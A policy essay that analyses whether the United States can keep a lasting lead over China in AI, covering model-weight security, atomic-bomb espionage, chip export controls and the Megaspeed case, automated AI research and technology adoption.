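Whether level 4 would be enough depends on how much the rival wants the model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a rational rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and consider espionage against the project justified. Anyone who wants a lead for that military advantage should therefore expect a level 5 attacker. If Beijing regards AI as one important industry among several, level 4 may be enough.

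The size of the file gives defenders of model weights one advantage. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer limits all outgoing traffic from that system to one megabyte a second, the same copy takes 23 days, which gives defenders a good chance of noticing. The limit hardly protects other secrets, because a researcher can memorize an idea, and Ding's 2,000 pages would probably get through in minutes.

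Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard. It also required a second person to approve access to weights. The standard was meant to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that single out the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended RAND's security levels, up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. In its own 2025 framework, OpenAI promised stronger security for more capable models but did not name a RAND level. None of the three companies claimed that its measures would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state. The companies may have improved their defences since, and they have good reason not to publish the details.

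Tight security also slows the leader down, because isolated networks and strict need-to-know rules make research harder. Companies that excluded foreign staff would lose many of their best people, and according to The Star's article, federal and Californian law forbids OpenAI from excluding anyone by nationality. In Gan's model, if half of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, security that slows the leader's research by 10% must cut diffusion by about 11% to keep a six-month lead from shrinking. If spying supplies less than that share of diffusion, level 5 security would shorten the lead in ordinary times. The better argument for level 5 is that it insures against one very large theft.

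### The Soviet bomb

The most famous case of a follower stealing from a leader is the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Many Americans had expected their monopoly to last much longer, and spies got much of the blame.

The most important of these spies was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including a sketch and the main dimensions. The bomb used shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction began, and squeezing it evenly enough had been one of the hardest problems at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

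A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet bomb project by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which implies a saving of roughly two to three years. On these estimates, spying shortened the Soviet lag by between a quarter and two fifths. The true figure may be lower. The historian Alex Wellerstein stresses that the supply of uranium and plutonium set the pace, so finishing the design sooner did not necessarily mean an earlier test. By 1951 Soviet physicists had tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design.

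The information Klaus Fuchs passed from the Manhattan Project spared Soviet physicists some dead ends, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors. It also had to check the information, because its leaders feared a deception. Similarly, a developer with stolen training methods still needs chips.

The comparison with atomic espionage fails for model weights, which are ready to use and which a thief can test within hours. The thief can also copy them, which no one can do with a bomb. The equivalent would have been Fuchs sending Moscow a working bomb and a machine for duplicating it, which would have ended the American monopoly in 1945. But AI models become outdated faster than early atomic bombs did. A 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949, while a four-year-old model is useless for most of the purposes that make governments want a lead.

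### The leader as its rival's supplier

The strongest claim about espionage is that a leader with poor security develops models for its rival as well as for itself. On the assumptions used above, a rival that stole the newest weights once a year would trail by about two months on average instead of six. If American developers sped up to get further ahead of China, each theft would give China the gains, and the extra speed would mainly bring both countries to dangerous models sooner.

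That assumes thefts succeed every year, even though the targets would presumably improve their defences after the first loss. Critics can also reply that a thief needs enough chips to run the model widely and skilled people to build the next one. Ding's company is a small example. Ding had inside knowledge and told investors that the company planned to copy Google's supercomputer, but there is no public sign that it ever built one.

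The reply is convincing for economy-wide competition, because a country with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. It is much weaker for uses that need few copies. In 2024 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the New York Times that the theft of its latest technology would probably not do great harm. Two years later Axios described the company's Mythos model as the most "cyber-lethal" threat in the world. A spy agency needs only a modest data centre to use such a model for hacking, and it can retrain the model to remove the safeguards.

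The shortage of skilled people may also stop protecting the leader. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a stolen model will provide much of the expertise needed to build its successor, and the thief will then be limited mainly by compute.

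## Access to advanced chips

A Chinese developer that copies a method, a set of answers or even a whole model still needs chips to use it. Chips also set the speed of its own research, which is the term *a* in Gan's equation. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent the same chips in other countries. A new Commerce Department rule began to close that route on 19 November 2026.

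### What developers need chips for

Developers use chips to pretrain new models, run experiments and serve customers. The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a pretraining run is

C ≈ 6ND

The computation needed to train a language model depends on how many weights it uses for each word fragment and how many fragments it trains on. For each fragment, each of those weights takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the software works out how to adjust the weight. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That kept 2,048 chips busy for just under two months. A model that used ten times as many weights per fragment and trained on ten times as much text would need a hundred times as many chip-hours.

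Experiments determine how good the next large training run will be. Researchers first test changes on small models, and many of the changes don't help. A developer with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. If Gan's assumption about compute and speed is right, a developer that lost half its chips would work about 30% more slowly.

Pretraining is harder to do with poor or scattered chips than running experiments or serving customers, because it requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks. Many experiments need only a small group of chips, and a customer's request can go to any machine large enough to hold the model. A developer short of good chips can therefore serve its customers on weaker ones and save its best cluster for pretraining.

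### How much each country has

Nobody publishes a full count of either country's AI chips. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of known AI clusters and China had 15%. Their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners disclose little. They also counted clusters by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

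Estimates of China's own production differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000, partly because it counted a stockpile of parts made in Taiwan. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, its output would have 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

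Comparisons of AI investment depend on whose money they include. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted $109 billion of private AI investment in the US in 2024 and $9 billion in China, a ratio of 12 to one. Those figures leave out Chinese state spending and most of what large companies spend on their own data centres. Bank of America included both when it forecast Chinese AI capital spending of up to $98 billion for 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta began that year planning to spend more than $300 billion together, so on this measure the ratio was a little over three to one. Capital spending is the better guide to compute, but a Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips gets less compute for its money.

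### Limits on sales

The October 2022 controls restricted both the chips China could buy and the equipment it needed to make its own. The restriction on chips covered only those that were fast and could also exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia slowed the H100's connections to other chips and sold the result in China as the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

BIS tightened both parts of the controls in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and set limits on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's TPP but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models for customers than to training them. In December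 2024 the government added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (Holland & Knight, 2024). This memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and Huawei needs it for its own chips.

In its last days, the Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, one of the rule's aims was to restrict China's access to computing power in data centres abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, and renting such computing power remained largely unrestricted for another 18 months.

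US policy on chip sales to China changed several times. The government stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after which Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced on 13 January that officials would consider license applications case by case.

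The BIS rule set strict conditions. An independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States, and the applicant had to list remote users from China and several other countries. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that exporters had to certify that the American market had enough supply, and that Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips when they passed through the country. Six weeks later, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

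### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Smuggled chips reach China, but the documented amounts are small. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain about 440 chips, or about a fifth of the number DeepSeek used for V3. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, and criminal cases support that. For example, a Californian man is charged with smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips, or roughly 10,000 at the same price.

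Renting involved much larger sums, and it was largely legal. The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. Published figures for its business range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion, but they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a claim from October 2025 that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. C4ADS values the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed imported from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. The $13.3 billion figure comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. It includes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count some hardware more than once.

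Those records show agreements for computing capacity through 2028 and billions of dollars in refundable deposits from Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore unit, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia, whether such a deal is legal depends partly on who really bought them. BIS now says its rules always required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's compute.

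The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). A Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months, but Nvidia says it had the department's permission. Megaspeed said there was no evidence of illicit transfers, and investigators in Singapore found too little evidence that its former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed a crime, according to Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

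The case became a political crisis in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American officials suspected her of spying for China. Beijing denied this, and the attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. In the same week, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Apex, to its Entity List, so they need licences for American technology and will probably not get them (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) lists the terms). Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* points out that a listing does not prove a crime. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia but regard it as a witness, a source told Reuters,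 according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026).

### The rule on remote access

BIS had already stated on 31 May that Chinese-owned companies need a licence to obtain advanced chips anywhere in the world (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). The November rule also covers chips that Chinese companies use over the internet but do not own.

The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips applies to data centres outside the United States that provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or certain other countries. That is about 750 H100 chips, at 15,832 TPP each. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that both the exporter and whoever holds the chips can be liable, even if the operator is American.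 An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between sites, because the threshold applies to linked data centres together. It also can't rent to a middleman who trains models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if their use changes. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS will decide case by case, so the effect depends on how many licences it grants. Separately, sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence unless the recipient is American.

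The threshold is low enough to rule out training a flagship model. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek V3's pretraining in a little over four months. China's largest training run so far, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, would take them two years. A developer could still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected operators, which would be enough for many experiments and for serving customers.

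The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS clearly has the authority for everything in the rule.

### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's forecast

On 26 November Reuters reported that one of China's leading developers had fallen behind schedule and that another could face long delays if it lost access to overseas computing power. The report, carried by The Business Times, cited unnamed people familiar with the companies. Neither company responded to requests for comment.

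Two of these people said Zhipu, or Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One of them said American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. The company had hoped to finish the model, which has roughly three trillion parameters, by the end of the year, but this person thought the new chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

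Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person who knows its operations said the company expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The same person said China doesn't have enough spare capacity to make up the loss, and estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It has reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

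The new rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain why Z.ai was already late. The forecasts for 2027 also depend on whether Moonshot's suppliers get licences and whether European operators find room below the threshold. People close to a company also have a reason to blame Washington for delays that have other causes. But the reported details are consistent with each other, and Moonshot's search for new suppliers is what one would expect if the threat were real. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which suggests that some Chinese customers have already left.

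Kyle Chan argues that blocking distillation slows post-training, while chip limits slow pretraining, which helps explain the timing. Developers post-train continually, so losing training examples can delay the next update within weeks. They plan large pretraining runs months ahead, so losing chips now delays a model that would have appeared in 2027. The two effects overlap, however, because a flagship model also needs post-training, which is presumably how the safeguards delayed GLM-5.5, and because post-training now takes so much compute that a chip shortage slows it too.

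A longer interval between releases would increase the measured lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. If Moonshot released a new flagship every 12 months instead of every six, its latest would be six months old on average instead of three, which would add three months to the company's average lag. Releases from other Chinese developers would fill part of the gap. Gan's model suggests that the lag for China as a whole would change more slowly. If the lag is six months, half of China's progress comes from its own research, and Chinese developers lose half their compute, the lag would eventually settle at just under eight months, but only about one month of that increase would appear in the first year. The increase could be larger if a chip shortage also made it harder for Chinese developers to use American ideas.

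### Whether China can do without American chips

Critics of the export controls point to how well Chinese developers have done despite them. According to The Straits Times, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence attributes the developers' rise to growing expertise and skill at adapting models to domestic hardware, and thinks it raises questions about how useful the controls are. His evidence is the 3% gap on LiveBench in October, a measure that can make a follower look closer than it is. The figure also comes from before the November rule, when Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's chips abroad. China's progress under controls with such a large loophole is weak evidence about how controls would work without it.

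Greater efficiency helps a follower reach a given level of capability with fewer chips. It does less to close the gap, because American developers can adopt the same techniques and apply them to far more compute. Chinese developers may also have achieved some of their efficiency with American help. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) complained to the Commerce secretary about Nvidia's work with DeepSeek, and Nvidia described that work as a way to promote its ecosystem.

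Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic substitute, and chip for chip they are far behind:

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second, 4-bit numbers | 2 × 10^15 | 35–50 × 10^15 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB a second | 19–22 TB a second |

By these figures, which Tom's Hardware compiled, matching the processing power of one Rubin would take about 18 to 25 of Huawei's chips. But developers care about the performance of the whole cluster. In 2025 Huawei joined 384 older Ascend chips into one system. SemiAnalysis estimated that this system had nearly twice the processing power of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent and used about four times as much electricity, but China can supply electricity more easily than chips.

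Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek is moving its code from Nvidia's software platform to Huawei's, and Zhipu has also been working with Huawei. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China still struggles to provide enough training capacity, and that Huawei's systems have not yet proved reliable over long periods. Even a small failure rate per chip becomes a serious problem when thousands of chips must work together for weeks.

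The strongest objection to the controls is that they could strengthen China's chip industry in the long run. Companies that can't buy or rent from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experienced customers. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to Huawei could eventually make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Supporters can answer that Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022 and discouraged purchases of the H20 even when Washington allowed them, so more American sales might not have prevented the shift. The disagreement is partly about timing, because someone who expects the decisive years of AI development to come soon will accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s in return for slowing China's AI progress now.

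Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for Chinese hardware. A late Kimi K4 would be weak evidence that the remote-access rule is working, because the crackdown on distillation would also explain the delay. Comparing developers would be more informative. According to Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. If the rule is working, Moonshot and Alibaba should lose ground to DeepSeek and Zhipu after 17 February. If all four fall behind, the crackdown on distillation is the more likely cause. The comparison will be of little use if BIS grants most of the licences.

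Chan judges Huawei by how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. One good model would show that such training is possible. If several developers pretrained new flagships on Ascend chips at their usual pace and stayed about seven months behind, critics of the controls would have a much stronger case than supporters. The controls would look more effective if developers used Ascend chips mainly to serve customers and kept waiting for Nvidia chips to do their large training runs.

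## Whether a lead of about a year can last

Only one model, GPT-4, has stayed at the frontier for about a year. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and no other model beat it on the Epoch Capabilities Index until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 352 days later. Epoch AI counts 17 new leaders between then and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. America's lead over China has been much steadier, averaging seven months, and Anthropic thinks the right policies could extend it to a year or two.

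### Turnover among American developers

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two possible explanations for this record. GPT-4 may have been exceptionally far ahead of its time, or competition may have become much fiercer since, with smaller improvements arriving faster. Both are probably true, but the lead has passed between companies less often than between models. GPT-5, for example, lost the top spot to GPT-5 Pro, another OpenAI model. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's table from September 2024 to June 2026, except for about three weeks in the spring of 2025 and three more late that year, when Google led.

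However, OpenAI's margins were often tiny. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, which is far too close to say which was better. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change at the top, and notes that several stays there would be longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were also within 22 points of one another on Arena in March 2026, so voters would prefer the first-placed model to the fourth only about 53% of the time.

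The American lead over China looks steadier than any one model's hold on the top spot, partly because the lead ends only when a Chinese model matches the best American one. A model loses the top spot whenever anyone, including its own developer, releases a better one. Suppose three American companies each release a flagship every six months, two months apart, and each release beats the one before. The top spot changes hands every two months, but a Chinese developer seven months behind the frontier can stay seven months behind throughout.

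The American companies are also more alike. They can all buy the best chips, and they hire one another's researchers. In Gan's steady-lead formula, a follower that does research as fast as the leader eventually catches up, however well the leader keeps its secrets. Chinese developers have far fewer chips, so their lag persists.

Epoch AI measured China's lag at 14 months in May 2024, and GPT-4 was the leading model for a year. Both leads come from a period when few companies had experience building such models. They show that a year's lead is possible, but they are weak evidence that a leader can regain such a lead once its followers have that experience.

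### Anthropic's case for 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's essay *2028* estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones as of May 2026, and describes two possible futures. In the first, the lead is 12 to 24 months by 2028 and still growing, so China doesn't get the equivalent of that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are a few months behind. That is close to the lag Epoch AI measures now, though Anthropic calls it "neck-and-neck". The second future, the bad outcome, is therefore largely a continuation of the present gap, but at a time when Anthropic expects AI to be far more powerful.

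The case for the longer lead rests mainly on compute. Anthropic cites a study which found that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Because more chips allow more experiments, Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to lead to better methods too. The longer lead depends on closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation. The new rule on remote access partly does the first, and the developers' stronger defences partly do the second.

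Anthropic would benefit from these policies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. This financial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, but Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months.

The upper figure is hard to reach by 2028 under any assumptions. A lag measured in calendar time can grow by at most one month per month, even if the follower makes no progress. If China was seven months behind at the end of November 2026, the earliest it could be 24 months behind is the end of April 2028.

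Gan's constant-speed equations allow a rough estimate for more realistic cases. Suppose that China starts six months behind and gets half of its progress from diffusion, and that American developers then have 11 times as much compute. On Gan's assumption about compute and speed, China's own research would run at about 30% of the American pace. The lead would then depend on how much diffusion the United States could stop:

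| Cut in diffusion | Lead after two years | Lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 months | 8.4 months |
| A quarter | 10.0 months | 11.2 months |
| Half | 12.8 months | 16.8 months |
| Three quarters | 16.8 months | 33.5 months |
| All | 22.8 months | Grows without limit |

Chip controls alone would not produce a year's lead in this calculation. With diffusion halved, the lead would pass 12 months by late 2028, which makes Anthropic's lower figure plausible. But halving diffusion would be difficult. If distillation accounts for half of it, American developers would have to stop distillation completely, or stop most of it and also close other channels. The table also assumes that all the restrictions take full effect at once and that nobody steals a leading model's weights. It may be too pessimistic about the lead, however, because a country short of chips would probably also find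 it harder to use foreign ideas.

### AI that does AI research

The equations leave out AI taking over AI research, the development that could change a lead most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes in unusual detail how far this has gone at the company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

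Tests with a fixed goal are more informative than people's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

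Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, presents an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large parts of the task under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

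These are measures of how Anthropic does research, and its models have improved much more slowly. In Epoch AI's table, the frontier rose from 150.0 points in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. The average since September 2024 is about 14, so the pace showed no sign of a sustained doubling. Faster research in the summer of 2026 would show up only in later models. Anthropic's explanation for the difference is that speeding up one stage of a process moves the bottleneck to another, and human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company.

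Automated research would widen America's lead if American developers had the best AI systems for research to themselves and far more chips to run them on. Anthropic expects that if AI did all the research, the pace would depend largely on the supply of compute, and this would favour the country with more compute.

But companies sell many of the models they use for their own research, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their research. A follower that gets access to a new model within weeks of its release also gets much of the benefit. It gains most if it mainly lacks skilled people, and less if it mainly lacks chips, because the AI systems doing its research have to wait for the same few chips. Automating AI research therefore makes the lead depend more on chip controls and on who can use the best models.

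### Keeping the best models back

A developer can keep a model from a rival by not releasing it publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix security flaws before others could exploit them. According to Anthropic, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in a month with the model's help than in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model appeared.

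The delay gave defenders an advantage and kept Chinese developers from distilling the model through public accounts. But Anthropic announced what the model could do, so competitors learned that such a model was possible, much as they had from OpenAI's announcement of o1.

A long delay is also expensive, because sales help pay for chips and a model is worth most when it is the best available. The lead changes about every seven weeks, so a company that held a model back for six months would typically see three others take the top spot before it went on sale. Anthropic expects close competition with China to push companies to release models faster.

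American developers could avoid that problem only by delaying their releases together, probably under government rules. If they all released models six months late, Chinese developers could learn only from older models, and the true American lead would grow. Published estimates of the lag would show China catching up, however, because they compare only the models that outsiders can test.

### The case against a lasting lead

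Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that a lead of about a year can last. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, written for the legal website Lawfare, they argue that AI knowledge is "leaky", so a leader's discoveries soon help its competitors. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, whose basic approach DeepSeek reproduced in four months. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how it was made. DeepSeek's V3 has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and even tells GPT-4's jokes.

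Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method of printing the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories, huge investments and tacit manufacturing skill, whereas AI methods spread much more easily. But AI developers also depend on chips made by extreme ultraviolet lithography. China could copy every American AI method and still lack the chips to use them at the same scale, so the durable lead in chipmaking may protect the lead in AI.

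Their examples show that methods spread quickly, but a leader can stay ahead if it keeps finding new ones. Chinese developers have had access to American papers and outputs since 2023 and are still about seven months behind. Arbel and Tokson also suggest that a leader who speeds up may bring its competitors closer. In Gan's model, a faster leader also speeds up the follower, but the lead still grows. If the leader in the example with a six-month lag doubled its speed, the follower would eventually do the same, and the lead would grow to nine months.

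Arbel and Tokson consider self-improving AI the best argument for a durable lead, but they doubt that progress would keep accelerating. More compute has brought diminishing returns in the past, and they expect chips and electricity to become the limits. China is expanding its electricity supply rapidly, an advantage that Anthropic also recognises. They conclude that competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. This conclusion holds only if the leader has slowed down by then. A follower that goes through the same acceleration a year later is still a year behind. The capability gap grows while progress is speeding up, but it closes if progress levels off, and a year's lead then soon matters very little.

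Their economic argument is stronger. Customers can switch easily between models, and many care more about price, speed or reliability than about having the most capable one. A company with a year's lead might still lose business to a cheaper rival. That would weaken its lead, since it needs the income to pay for chips.

### Why a year is worth more than it used to be

METR, a research organisation, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. According to Anthropic, this length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. A lead of L months with a doubling time of D months means that the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower's:

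| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 24 months | 10.8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The last column is hypothetical. If progress became twice as fast again, six months would bring as much progress as a year does now. The middle column fits recent models well. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year later. A developer exactly a year behind would have been offering a model like Sonnet 3.7 while the leader offered Opus 4.6.

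A factor of eight in task length does not mean eight times as much economic or military power. A model that can do a 12-hour job might transform some kinds of work and make no difference to others. A year's lead also looks less dramatic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where it has been about 14 points throughout the past two years. Task length is also getting harder to measure, because Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is about as far as METR could measure without new tasks.

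Faster progress also makes a lead of a given number of months harder to keep. In Gan's model, the lead shrinks somewhat when research accelerates in both countries.

### What would change each side's mind

The lag grows until a better Chinese model appears, so it will probably rise in early 2027 whether or not a year's lead can last. If China was seven months behind in late November 2026 and no Chinese developer released a better model until mid-2027, the lag would briefly exceed a year. A single strong release could then cut it to six months.

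A fairer test is to measure the lag on the day a new best Chinese model comes out. For Kimi K2.6, it was five months by Epoch AI's method. If the release-day lag exceeded 12 months for two Chinese flagship models in a row, while the best American models kept improving, it would be hard to argue that leaks make such a lead impossible. Private tests would have to show the same result, because distilled models may do better on public tests than on private ones.

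Anthropic's forecast would look wrong if the lag on release day stayed at five to seven months through the end of 2027 even though distillation had fallen sharply and the government had refused most licences for remote access. Under the assumptions behind the table of diffusion cuts, halving diffusion should have widened the lead to about ten months by then. If officials grant the licences freely, the same lag would not be evidence against the forecast, because nobody would have tried Anthropic's policy.

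The effect of automated research needs a separate test. If the American frontier rose by 28 points a year instead of 14 for a year or more, there would be good reason to doubt Arbel and Tokson's expectation of diminishing returns. Whether the lead also widened would depend on how much Chinese developers sped up.

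## The spread of AI through each economy

Even a two-year lead would do little for a country whose firms barely used the better models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adoption usually decides which great power gains from a new technology, and that it matters much less who invented it. (Like Qian, Ding calls adoption "diffusion".)

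### Ding's theory and the American case

Ding's theory covers general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving and have uses in most industries. He argues that a technology like the electric motor raises national productivity only once thousands of firms have reorganised their work around it, which takes decades. Those firms need ordinary engineers more than star inventors, so he puts most weight on "skill infrastructure", the schools and training that produce such engineers in large numbers. This differs from the usual view, which he calls leading-sector theory, that a country rises by dominating the most important new industry.

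Ding's best-known case is how the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914. As he told The Wire China, the United States was then very far from the scientific frontier, and Britain and Germany led in chemistry. German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But American factories were quicker to adopt new machine tools, which cut metal and wood so precisely that parts became interchangeable. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By about 1909, American factories had roughly twice as much machine power per worker as British ones.

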